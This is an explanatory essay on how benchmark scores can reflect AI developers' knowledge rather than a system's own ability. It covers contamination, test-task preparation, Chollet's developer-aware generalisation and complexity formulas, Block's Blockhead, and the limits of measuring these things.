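# The trap of developer experience in AI benchmarks: whose skill a score measures

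## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a system's score is the share it gets right. Technology executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why such tests have worked. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) lists the format's advantages: every system faces the same test, anyone can repeat the result, another run costs little, and the method suits almost any task.

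Benchmarks for systems that learn from examples usually divide their items into a training set and a test set. The developer may use the training items in any way but must keep the test items out of training, and only the test items count towards the score. ("Developer" here means everyone who shapes a system before the test, including programmers, trainers, people who make the data and people who build the surrounding software.) Without this division, a program that only stored every question with its answer would get full marks but couldn't answer any other question. The textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (2021) recounts that TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings first released on CD-ROM in 1988, already had the split. It also says that speech researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

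According to statistical theory, test items should be kept hidden until the end of development. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay points out that practitioners instead put them on the internet. A developer can therefore usually read the test before building the system to be tested.

People mostly care about a high score for what it implies beyond the 14,042 questions in the set, and they tend to draw several inferences at once. Even the most modest inference, that the system would do about as well on similar questions, needs care. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

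A bolder inference is that the score measures a named capability, such as reasoning. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. This inference often has little support. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks across 53 models and reports cases where benchmarks with a similar format correlate more strongly than benchmarks that supposedly test the same concept.

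The boldest inference from a benchmark score is that the system could cope with tasks for which nobody prepared it. Skill is how well a system performs a given task, while ability is the capacity to acquire skill at tasks it was not prepared for. A score measures skill directly, but ability has to be inferred. Psychologists infer it from intelligence tests by using many different tasks and by assuming, as Chollet notes, that people do not practise for them. In humans, skill at even a single game is fairly safe evidence of ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and can use the same ability to learn other things. The inference is less safe for a chess program, which may have become strong in some other way.

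### A number-series test

Suppose someone publishes a test of number series, a common kind of puzzle in IQ tests. Each item shows a few numbers and asks for the next one. Every item is either an arithmetic progression, where each number exceeds the one before by a fixed amount (2, 5, 8, 11, ?), or a geometric progression, where each number is a fixed multiple of the one before (3, 6, 12, 24, ?).

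An engineer reads through the items, notices this, and writes a few lines of code that score 100%. The program subtracts each number from the next. If the differences are all equal, it adds that difference to the last number and prints the result. If they aren't, it divides each number by the one before, and if those ratios are all equal, it multiplies the last number by the ratio. For 2, 5, 8, 11, each difference is 3, so the program prints 14.

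A program that checks only for a constant difference or a constant ratio fails on the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ?. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the ratios are 1, 2, 1.5 and about 1.67. Many people who have never heard of the Fibonacci sequence will work out, after some thought, that each number is the sum of the two before it, and answer 8.

The engineer found the rule, which is the interesting part of a number series, before the program ran. In one sense the program still solved the test, because it continues progressions perfectly, including ones the engineer never considered, such as 17, 29, 41, ?. In Chollet's view, when a program encodes an engineer's solution to an IQ-test item, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and the code is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes down a proof. ARC Prize similarly warns in *ARC-AGI Series*, a page about the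 puzzle benchmark that grew out of Chollet's paper, that a score can measure the developer's cleverness at encoding knowledge.

Separating training items from test items does not solve this problem. If the test's author writes a thousand new progressions and shows them to nobody, the program still scores 100%, and by the usual standard it has generalised. Although every item is new to the program, the engineer already knew the idea behind them. To distinguish the program's ability from the engineer's, the test needs a kind of series that the engineer did not anticipate. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success on cases that neither the system nor its developer has met.

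If the program passed the Fibonacci item tomorrow, that would not settle much either. The engineer could add a third check in a minute, and the engineer would then have solved that item too.

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) identified nine common types of IQ test question and wrote about 960 lines of code to handle some of them, including rules that checked for arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions and Fibonacci series. The program averaged an IQ of about 96 over twelve tests, with scores from 59 to 112.5, although a human had to reformat most of the questions first. Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail any test that strayed from the usual question types. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) adds that the program was an undergraduate project and that it passed tests it had not met before. This is true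 of the program, but its makers may have already seen some of those tests, since they name several of them among the tests they had analysed for question types.

### Four explanations for a misleading score

Complaints about inflated benchmark scores often run together four things that have different causes and need different remedies.

Contamination is the presence of test items in a system's training data. If the number-series test and its answer key were on a web page that went into a language model's training text, the model could produce 14 after 2, 5, 8, 11 from memory, without using the rule. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect by training dozens of language models from scratch on text that included varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply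 at around 100, and larger models gained more. Extra training on fresh text reduced the gain.

Developers can overfit to a reused test set without reading any of its items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit models to be tested on the same hidden set and learn the score each time. Someone who submits 500 variants of a number-series program and keeps the highest-scoring one has partly selected for luck, since that variant may just suit those particular items.

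*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle, and its results suggest that overfitting matters less in practice than one might fear. Kaggle shows entrants their score on one part of the test set throughout the competition and uses the other part only once, for the final ranking. Heavy overfitting would have made final scores lower than the public ones, but in the classification contests the gap was typically under one percentage point, even among the highest-scoring entries. However, both parts of the test set normally came from the same source, so the comparison could not have detected the effect of anything entrants knew about the kind of task.

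Preparation for a known kind of task exploits that knowledge. The developer gives the system practice at the sort of question that is coming, without using any actual test item. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model with three school-style maths problems in its training data may have to reason its way through a fourth, while a model with 10,000 of them may get through the next by completing a familiar pattern. They count such preparation as a type of contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, prefer to keep it separate from contamination and say that it is not malpractice. Keeping the terms separate seems better, because the two practices leave different evidence.

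The researchers compared 56 models from 2024 or earlier. With the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, the gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

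Memorised test items could explain the original gaps, so the researchers ran another check. HellaSwag is a benchmark of common-sense questions that normally scores a model by which of four answers it rates as the most likely continuation. The newer models had no clear advantage in that format, but they had a large advantage when the researchers listed the four answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does. The questions were the same in both formats, which suggests that the advantage came from practice at multiple choice rather than from leaked answers.

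The engineer's case is a solution found by the developer, who works out how to do the task and builds the method into the system. It differs from preparation in who finds the rule. A model trained on 10,000 progressions may discover the constant difference itself, whereas the engineer's program was given the rule. The two can overlap, as when a developer writes out worked solutions and trains a model on them.

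Testing on new items of the same kind largely corrects for contamination and for overfitting to a reused test, but not for preparation or for solutions found by the developer, because those draw on knowledge of the kind of task rather than of particular items. Only these last two make up the trap of developer experience, the mistake of crediting a machine with what its makers knew about the test.

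### Where a developer's work enters a language model

Developers don't need to write an if-statement about constant differences into a present-day language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Developers build these models in stages, and each stage gives them a chance to prepare the model for a test.

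In pretraining, the developer first collects and filters a huge body of text and other material, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal connection strengths until it is good at predicting how a text continues. The training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Post-training then refines the model, partly through further training on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to rewarded outputs. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward, so practice takes little human work once someone has a stock of problems. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

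A harness is the software that supplies a finished model's prompts, memory, tools and control loop. It lets the model work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal instead of giving one reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) discusses the unsettled vocabulary. Many people call a harness a "scaffold", while an "evaluation harness" is separate software that runs and grades a test.

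A developer who wanted 100% on the number-series test could use any of three methods, and the score would look the same each time. They could add pages of worked progressions to the pretraining text, generate a million progressions and reward the model for continuing them correctly, or leave the model unchanged and add one sentence to the harness telling the model to check the differences first and then the ratios.

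Anyone can open the engineer's program and read its two rules, but outsiders can seldom inspect a leading language model this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay compares outsiders to an examiner who has only the marks of two students, a weaker one who crammed and a better one who did not.

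## The argument and its premises

Chollet built an argument on the same worry about machines that the examiner has about students. He doesn't number his steps, but they amount to these:

1. If developers know a task in advance, they can solve it in advance.
2. They can then put the solution into the system.
3. Nobody can tell from the score who found the solution.
4. Intelligence lies in finding solutions, not in executing them.

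It follows that a high score on a task the developers knew about is weak evidence of the machine's own intelligence.

Chollet describes an engineer who writes a program to solve an IQ-test item. He calls the program the crystallised output of the engineer's thinking, and he places the intelligence in the thinking. We know the engineer is intelligent because the engineer could also solve a quite different puzzle, which the program can't do. Chollet argues that his field confuses a process with its product and credits the finished program with the intelligence that went into making it.

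### Can developers solve the task first?

Developers can do this for many tests, sometimes with little effort. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recall that in 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computers to take IQ tests and doubted that anyone would accept soon. Sanghi and Dowe had already done it in 2003, with their short program and a list of 25,143 words.

But knowing what a task is differs from knowing how to do it. Mathematicians can state exactly what a proof of an open conjecture must establish and still have no proof to give a machine. The first premise is therefore true only of tasks that people can do, and it weakens as the task description gets vaguer. An engineer who knew only that the test would contain "puzzles" could not have written the two-rule program for number series.

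Developers who can't supply the answers may still be able to supply a method. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed the abilities people were known to use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a chess machine would need such abilities too. But a program could win by searching through possible moves, and what researchers learned from building one applied to little except similar board games. Chollet argues that although people can use general abilities to learn chess, there is no clear way to get from chess skill to those abilities.

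### Putting the solution into the system

Chollet quotes the computer scientist Richard Friedberg, who wrote in 1958 about getting machines to translate or to solve problems with imagination. Friedberg said we must either reduce the activity to a science so exact that we can tell the machine how to do it, or develop a machine that can do it without being told precisely how. Hand-written solutions need such a science, but nobody has one for a great many tasks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph.

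Chollet argues that developers can put a solution into a system by writing rules, but can also "buy" skill with data. If writing rules were the only way, the argument would have a serious gap. He imagines a table of stored questions and answers that, given an unfamiliar question, returns the answer to the most similar stored question.

Suppose such a table holds only the series 2, 5, 8, 11, with the answer 14. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, it will return 14 again, although the right answer is 15. The developer can fix that by adding the second series, and then a few million more, until nearly every progression the test might contain has its own entry. The score climbs towards 100%, but the table still handles unfamiliar series as crudely as it did at the start. Chollet says a table like this could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited examples, including any video game.

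In 2019 Chollet thought that the deep-learning systems of the day were conceptually similar to his table, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim about particular systems. *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines the idea that language models work by looking up stored patterns and concludes that it is highly implausible in the cases the paper discusses. Chollet says that a machine that learns may well be intelligent. He argues only that exposure to data doesn't guarantee intelligence.

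### What nobody can read off a score

The third premise is close to a truism, since 100% is the same number whoever did the work. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives an example with a human cheat. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Whatever the first grandmaster plays, Jones plays against the second, and he copies the second's reply back to the first. He appears to be holding his own against two of the best players in the world, while in fact they are playing each other. (Block had heard that the story was true.)

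The premise concerns only the score, and it doesn't rule out finding the answer by other means. Watching Jones for five minutes would show what he was doing, and reading the engineer's code would reveal the two rules.

Some people think behavior should be enough to judge whether a machine is intelligent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They point out that we infer people's intelligence from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check for understanding. Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines.

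The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the *Nature* piece on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He says that when we judge a person by their answers, we already know a human brain produced them, and we assume the person isn't reading them off a phone. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. A glance is normally enough in a grocer's shop, but not if you learn that many people have spent a long time making convincing fake fruit and that some of it may be in front of you. He doesn't think this extra doubt is prejudice.

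Maudlin seems right about this. How a system came to give its answers is ordinary evidence, and leaving it out doesn't make the comparison fairer. But the *Nature* comment relies on more than one test. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, it considers increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation to olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and then to revolutionary scientific discoveries. This breadth counts for something, because preparing separately for fifty tasks is harder than preparing for one. It counts for less than it would in a person, because, as Chollet notes, developers usually know every task in a multi-task benchmark beforehand and so can prepare for the whole set.

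### Why should it matter who found the solution?

The last premise is the most disputed. If a program continues every arithmetic progression correctly, someone might reasonably ask why it matters where the rule came from, since the behaviour is the same either way.

Block's paper contains the best-known answer. He was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. This view refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because the language has finitely many words and only so many can be typed in an hour. A very large team picks out the conversations in which the second party's remarks make sense. To keep the character consistent, the team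 might have the machine reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up. It will reply sensibly to anything, but if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on show belongs to its programmers.

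Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a consensus among them that Blockhead would not be intelligent. They disagree about why, and about whether it matters.

One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block himself roughly estimates the number of conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge mostly to common words and still gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than an atom. McDermott also describes a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing never meant to define thinking and needed his test to work only in the actual world, where no such table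 exists.

Block's table of replies to every hour-long conversation wouldn't fit in the universe, but he can answer that he was refuting a definition, which takes only a possible counterexample. The objection also has little force for benchmarks, because a table of answers to the 14,042 questions in MMLU would fit on a phone.

Another response adds a condition about size. McDermott reports that Dowe (who later worked on the IQ-test program) and Alan Hájek wanted any machine that takes Turing's test to be reasonably small, so that it must have compressed what it knows about the world. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formula. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the measure is log₂ m divided by mb. A table of 1,000 entries at 100 bits each scores about 10/100,000, or 0.0001. Doubling the number of entries lowers the score to about 0.00005,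 because the storage doubles while the logarithm barely increases. Blockhead's table is so large that its score is almost zero.

A size limit rules out Blockhead, but not the number-series program written by Chollet's engineer. The engineer compressed the subject very well, into a program a few lines long that can continue any number of progressions.

McDermott's own reply is more radical. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Someone could then apply automatic transformations that compute and store each of its replies in advance, much as programmers now precompute results to speed up software. The result would be Block's table. McDermott says that if we would credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the optimised version with them too, so we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

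McDermott's case doesn't undermine the argument about benchmarks, whatever it does to Block's conclusion. It works only if no people act out the conversations to fill the table. If people did fill it that way, he thinks the table would essentially be a recording of *their* mental states. A developer who writes solutions into a system makes the same kind of recording on a smaller scale.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the view that Block attacked. It agrees that his machine, Blockhead, lacks intelligence but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than to its inner processes. If that is right, a good enough examiner could in principle detect Blockhead's lack of intelligence from its behaviour alone. An examiner could do the same with the engineer's program by giving it the Fibonacci sequence, but not with a test that contains only progressions.

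In a footnote, Block adds a qualification that matters a good deal for the fourth premise. He says that his machine would be exactly as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. So for Block a machine's origin doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. Origin is a clue to what the machine had to do for itself. If the developer supplied the rule for arithmetic progressions, the machine didn't need to find it, and its success on progressions gives us no reason to think it could have.

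The argument applies when a machine's makers supply the particular answers, so it does not count against every machine that people design. If the makers instead gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, Block says, its intelligence would be its own, even though they made it intelligent.

The claim that intelligence lies in finding solutions is still partly a choice of definition. Chollet admits that other definitions may be valid and defends his own as useful. A reader who prefers to call the number-series program intelligent can still accept the rest of the argument if the conclusion changes from "weak evidence of intelligence" to "weak evidence of how the machine will do when nobody has supplied a solution". The second version is more modest and probably more useful to anyone choosing a system.

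### Moving the goalposts

All this can sound like an excuse to people who build AI systems. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who observed that every time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking", a pattern known as the "AI effect". He also quotes Reed, who remarks that a person who beat the world chess champion would seem very bright, whereas a machine stops seeming intelligent once we know how it works. Chen and colleagues are more critical, writing that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" are a dogma rather than compelling scientific theories.

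Chollet replies that the complaint again confuses process with product. The researchers who created a chess program displayed intelligence in creating it, and critics who deny that the program is intelligent aren't retracting anything. He also argues that skill at a single task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

That is a good answer to McCorduck's chorus, because Chollet commits in advance to what would count as intelligence. A system that picked up a wide range of skills nobody had prepared it for would satisfy him, and he couldn't consistently ask for something else afterwards. It is a less complete answer to Reed. Some critics do withdraw the word "intelligent" as soon as they understand a mechanism, and Chollet's argument doesn't justify this. Block, for one, expects human thought to turn out "much more mechanical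 than some people like to think".

The argument can also become the dogma that Chen and colleagues describe. Much of what people know is now in the training data of language models, so a sceptic could respond to any success by saying that the developers must have prepared the system for it somehow. To avoid this, the sceptic needs to say what the preparation was, or at least what result would show that there hadn't been any.

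### Evolution and school

If a solution supplied by someone else doesn't count as one's own skill, human abilities would seem not to count either. Millions of years of evolution shaped our brains, and then our parents and teachers taught us.

Chollet accepts that evolution prepared us, and gives an example. Shown a few points on a flat map and asked for the shortest route through all of them, people quickly find one that is close to the shortest. When asked for the *longest* route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Finding short routes resembles the navigation our ancestors had to do, whereas they had no need to find long ones.

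Chollet denies that evolution could have supplied much of what we now do. Natural selection passes information to our genes slowly, and only about things that affected survival and stayed the same for long periods. On the theory he favours, we inherit a modest set of assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space, which we largely share with other primates. Someone who continues the sequence 2, 5, 8, 11 probably uses an inherited sense of small numbers, but they haven't inherited a rule for arithmetic progressions. Nor have they inherited linear algebra or the ability to play the piano, which Chollet mentions as things people can do although nothing in their evolution required them. So if we treat evolution as our developer, people still succeed at tasks that played no part in our evolution.

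In school, however, teachers often do know what will be in the exam. The objection seems correct there, but it doesn't weaken the argument. If a tutor has drilled a child on number series, her score may be a poor measure of how she handles new problems, for the same reason that the score of the engineer's program is. The argument applies to anyone whose preparation we don't know about, and machines are the harder case mainly because their preparation can be much more extensive.

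The two sides disagree about how much the extent of preparation matters. Critics often say that children learn from few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. In a passage discussed under the Daily Nous post, Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. ARC Prize, however, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to match the learning efficiency of humans. Either master would do equally well if you needed someone to play chess for you tomorrow, but the one-year master would be the better choice to take up an unfamiliar game next month.

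### When skill is all you want

Chollet concedes that cases like tomorrow's chess game exist. He writes that performance at a task is a perfectly appropriate measure of success if handling the task as specified is the system's whole purpose. A firm that needs to continue arithmetic progressions should buy the engineer's program and need not care who found the rule. The same applies to someone who wants a machine only to play chess.

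The concession holds only if the test captures everything the buyer wants. Chollet mentions that winning entries in Kaggle competitions are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem behind it. And the designers of a domestic robot or a fully self-driving car can't list beforehand every situation it will meet. A score on tasks they planned for is a poor guide to how the system will cope with the unexpected, which is what the buyer then wants to know.

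A pass is weaker evidence of general ability the more likely it is that someone prepared the system for the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the test you think a system is equally likely to have or lack some general ability. Systems with the ability pass 90% of the time. Systems without it pass 90% of the time if somebody has prepared them and 10% if nobody has. If you are sure that nobody prepared the system, a pass should raise your confidence in the ability from 50% to 90%. If you think that half of the systems without the ability were prepared, those systems pass half the time overall, and a pass should raise your confidence only to about 64%. If you are sure that all of them were prepared, your confidence should stay at 50%.

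Learning that developers prepared a system for a test shouldn't lower confidence in its ability below 50%. This knowledge removes a reason to believe in the ability but doesn't give a reason to disbelieve in it. A model that has practised on a million progressions may also be able to continue the Fibonacci sequence, but testing it on more progressions won't show whether it can.

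## Measuring what the developer put in

Chollet separates two meanings of "generalisation". System-centric generalisation is success on cases the system hasn't encountered, whether or not its developer has. Engineers measure it when they test an image classifier on photographs that weren't in its training data. Developer-aware generalisation is success on cases that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

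Chollet remarks that the second notion is the same as the first if you count the developer as part of the system. The number-series program and its engineer, counted as one system, had encountered progressions before the test.

Taken literally, the word "met" would mean that the program shows developer-aware generalisation on almost every item, since the engineer had probably never seen the series 17, 29, 41 either. ARC Prize's wording, which asks for problems that a system's creators "did not anticipate", is better because the engineer did anticipate progressions in general. But an engineer who expected only arithmetic progressions, and whose program then also faced geometric ones, had anticipated part of the task, and a yes-or-no definition can't express how much. Chollet tries to quantify this with his formulas.

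### The length of the shortest program

The formulas rest on algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints s. If s is a 1,000-digit string that alternates 0 and 1, H(s) is small, because a very short program can print "01" 500 times. A record of 1,000 coin flips almost never has a pattern that would shorten the program. The shortest program then has to contain nearly the whole record, so H(s) is about 1,000 bits.

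A second quantity, H(s₁|s₂), is the length of the shortest program that prints s₁ when given s₂ as input. Suppose s₁ is the coin-flip record and s₂ is a copy with one digit wrong. The program then needs only the position of the error, which takes about 10 bits for 1,000 positions, and a little code to correct it. In this sense, s₂ contains nearly all of the information in s₁.

Programs are strings too, so Chollet applies the same idea to solutions. In his notation, Sol is the shortest program that performs a task at or above a chosen skill level, θ, and IS is the intelligent system before it trains on the task, including everything its developer built in. H(Sol|IS) therefore measures how much of the solution the system lacks before training.

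### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet defines a system's priors for a task as

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol|IS)] / H(Sol)

The numerator is the number of bits of the solution that the system already has. Dividing by H(Sol) turns this into a fraction, close to 0 if the system starts with nothing relevant and close to 1 if the developer has built in the solution.

Experience is the relevant information that the system then gets from training:

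E = Σₜ [H(Sol|ISₜ) − H(Sol|ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

ISₜ is the system at step t, and dataₜ is the data it receives at that step. Each bracket measures how much the new data reduce the missing part of the solution, and Σₜ adds up the steps. A repeated example adds nothing to E if the system absorbed it the first time. If it didn't, the same information counts again, so E can exceed 1 for a system that learns inefficiently.

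The last ingredient is generalisation difficulty, which depends on how far the training leaves the system from a solution. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If every training series is an arithmetic progression, TrainSol needs only the constant-difference rule. If the test also contains geometric progressions, the ratio rule has to come from elsewhere. Chollet's basic measure of difficulty is H(Sol|TrainSol)/H(Sol), the fraction of the solution that TrainSol doesn't supply. His developer-aware version also subtracts whatever was in the system from the start:

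GD = H(Sol|TrainSol, IS) / H(Sol)

The engineer's program contains the ratio rule, so its GD is close to zero even if every series in the test is new to it.

This formula differs slightly from the verbal definition. Suppose the engineer knew about the Fibonacci sequence but left it out of the system, and a learning program later discovered it unaided. Under the verbal definition, the program would get no credit, because the engineer already knew the sequence. It would get credit under the formula, which depends only on what was in the system. The formula seems fairer, but applying it requires knowing what was in the system, so outsiders who don't know that are safer with the verbal definition.

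For one task and one course of training, the core of Chollet's intelligence measure is

GD / (P + E)

A system scores well if it gets far beyond its training with little built-in knowledge and little data. Chollet divides how far it gets by the knowledge and data it used, and multiplies the result by the skill level reached. He averages this over the courses of training that bring the system to that level, weighting each by its probability. He then averages over all the tasks in a chosen scope, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more.

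### A 1,000-bit illustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One developer writes all but 20 bits of the solution into a system that does no training. Another builds a learner that starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 400 more from its training data. The learner's initial state and the shortest training solution together leave 500 bits of the solution unaccounted for. Both systems reach the same skill.

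| | Hard-coded system | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| H(Sol) | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| H(Sol\|IS) | 20 bits | 900 bits |
| P | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 |
| GD | at most 0.02 | 0.5 |
| GD / (P + E) | about 0.02 | 1 |

The hard-coded system's generalization difficulty (GD) can't exceed 0.02, because only 20 bits were missing at the start and TrainSol can only reduce that number. A benchmark would give the two systems equal scores, but Chollet's ratio is about fifty times higher for the learner.

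### Nobody can compute these numbers

Nobody could fill in that table for a real case. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls generalisation difficulty "completely uncalculateable" and correctly guesses that a way of calculating it would lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program could work out H, the complexity, for any string. You could then write another program that checks all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above one million bits. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that supposedly needs a program longer than that.

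Approximation doesn't make the formulas usable either. Gurevich's (2024) critique, *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* cites a related theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which says that every formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove that any particular string is that complex.

Any working program gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But P depends on the difference between two complexities, and upper limits on both don't give a limit on their difference. In the illustration, suppose 1,000 bits was the length of the shortest program anyone had written. If a programmer then found a solution of 100 bits, P for the hard-coded system would fall from 0.98 to 0.8, even though the system hadn't changed.

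Algorithmic complexity also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, so the formula doesn't count the work a learner does to compute an answer from what it has. A deterministic program can't add more than a trivial amount of information to what it receives. If the learner finished with Sol itself, its initial state and its data must together have contained all 1,000 bits, and P + E would be at least about 1 instead of 0.5. The figures in the table are possible only if the learner reached the same skill with a different program or made some lucky random choices. If P + E were 1, the learner's ratio would be 0.5, still about 25 times that of the hard-coded system.

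*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists this among three apparent paradoxes in information theory and attributes it partly to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. The paper proposes "epiplexity", a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and gives practical ways to estimate it. Chollet had already mentioned efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions to his measure.

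### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. This is usually considered minor, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. Gurevich objects that this fixed length can be arbitrarily large and that GD is a ratio. In his example, a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 100 give a GD of 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every complexity, the same task has a GD of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1.

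In the illustration, the same change would cut the learner's lead from a factor of fifty to a factor of two. With a million bits added to every complexity, the hard-coded system's P would drop from 0.98 to about 0.001. Its overall ratio would be about 1,020, and the learner's would be about 2,000.

An older proposal has the same weakness. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as a weighted sum of an agent's performance over all environments that a computer could simulate. The weights depend on a reference machine, which serves as the language. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment, one can choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in that environment.

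The obvious reply is to choose a simple machine and stick to it, and *Universal Intelligence* suggests limiting the machine's complexity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tried this with BF, a very simple programming language. The results stayed qualitatively the same after a range of minor changes to the language. BF was the first and only reference machine the researchers tried, which gave them some hope that it wasn't special, though they counted it as a single data point. Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, settle on a suitable language. As long as everyone uses the same reasonable language, the objection seems only to rule out reading much into the exact value of P or GD. The uncomputability of H is a more serious problem.

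### What researchers measure instead

One way round the problem is to use Levin complexity instead, which counts a program's running time as well as its length and is computable. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which uses Levin complexity to grade sequence puzzles much like the number series. Each puzzle has one explanation that is much simpler than its rivals, so the answer is unambiguous. The C-Test formally measures how hard a series is, but not how much of the answer a test-taker's developer supplied.

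In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) criticised Chollet's framework for lacking a quantitative measure of generalisation difficulty, and built one. In their test, a system writes programs in a restricted language. Each program is a network of ready-made blocks, so they can compare two programs by structure without running either. A task is difficult if its reference program is unlike those in the training set. This corresponds to Chollet's basic measure of difficulty because it compares the task with the training, not with what the developer built into the system.

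Other researchers have tried to measure how much information a learner needs beyond its training data. A learner needs some inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. For example, countless rules fit the sequence 2, 5, 8, 11, and most of them don't give 14 as the next number. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) defines a task's difficulty as the information needed, beyond the training data, to pick out the rules that generalise. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) interprets Chollet's generalisation difficulty in the same way and estimates it directly, where earlier work had only put an upper limit on it. Such an estimate measures how much help a system needs with a task, but not who provided that help.

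The closest practical counterpart to H(Sol|IS) comes from research on language models. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a trained model. Their candidate programs contain a compressed set of examples for further training, a small set of extra weights for the model, or only a prompt. The length of the shortest candidate that reaches the score is an upper limit on the information the model lacked.

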